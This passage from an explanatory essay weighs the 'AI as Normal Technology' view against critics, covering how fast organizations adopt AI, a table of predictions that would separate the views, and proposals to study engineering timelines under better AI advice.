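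Use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically with GPT-5, which partly supports the other side. A better design removed this barrier almost immediately, without requiring users to learn anything. A similar fix would be much harder for air traffic control, another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

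*AI is not normal technology*, an online forum reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan himself defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research. He also says that AI is advancing very rapidly at such research, so this exception may become relevant soon.

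The latest version of the argument puts more weight on removing obstacles. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, while the speed of human and organizational change limits how fast society is transformed. In drug development, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. They write that many people stop there, when they should next ask whether trials can be made faster. Drexler would probably agree, although he seems to expect that more such delays can be shortened.

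The two sides may agree that businesses will have good AI advisers. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post about an interview with Narayanan, he described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. If he expects this, he must think a company with such an adviser could still take a long time to change.

### Facts that would separate these views

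Neither side has set out its predictions in the form below, but they follow fairly directly from the arguments.

| What to measure | If AI direction is very powerful | If organizations set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Output after a year of AI direction with the same staff and machines | Doubles or more | Rises modestly |
| Gap between the best and average firms | Shrinks as average firms catch up | Stays about the same or widens |
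| Organizations that refuse to change | Quickly lose work to newcomers | Keep most of their work for years |
| Time from a better model to a changed workplace | Falls with each new model | Stays about the same |

The first row would be the most informative, because researchers could test it with a randomized trial in ordinary factories. The second row could mislead in the early years, because if the best firms adopt AI first, the gap between them and average firms will widen even if average firms are about to catch up.

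Popular evidence such as a new model's test scores or the number of people with chatbot accounts cannot settle the question, because it measures capability or access rather than whether organizations have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a disappointing model should not make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough less. According to a talk abstract from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Narayanan complains that current evidence overemphasizes capabilities.

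They also make a prediction about capabilities, which is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, even the best AI adviser would often misjudge how a rival or a parliament will react to a plan. Forecasting tournaments can test the part about geopolitical events much sooner than anyone can test predictions that span decades.

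Other parts of their view are harder to test. They say their main claim is about how AI affects society, not about any particular effect, so it could fit either a fast or a slow decade. Their prediction of "decades" is more specific, but critics would have to wait a long time to prove it wrong.

### What the forecasts can show

The tenfold estimate is most useful for showing which assumption to investigate. Changing the factor for better-run organizations from 3 to 1.39 cuts the total by more than half, so a good study of what separates top firms from average ones would improve the estimate a lot. The arithmetic cannot show that any of the three gains will happen.

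Some evidence also suggests that people forecast technology better than its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published predictions of what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose overall view of AI is radically different from his, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social impacts were mostly wrong even in direction, a point he conceded. This is only one forecaster, but the forecasts in this section depend mainly on how people and organizations will react.

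Total output may also be the wrong thing to forecast. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, argue that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to build. An oracle's owner who needs a vaccine plant or 500 ships could not tell how long those would take to build, even knowing that total output would rise tenfold.

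Denain and Ho propose that researchers pick a specific technology, work out an engineering path to it, and vary the assumptions about AI to see how the timeline changes. They know of only one public example, a design for solar power that could double in capacity within weeks, and it assumes abundant robot labour. Researchers could do the same for a plan carried out by people, listing the approvals, deliveries and training courses and estimating how much time better advice would save on each.

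Such a study would not need to imagine what a superhuman adviser might think of. If ordinary staff could build the ships in two years with advice as good as the best human experts could give, they could presumably do it at least as fast with better advice. But if the study found no way to finish in two years, a superhuman adviser might still find one.
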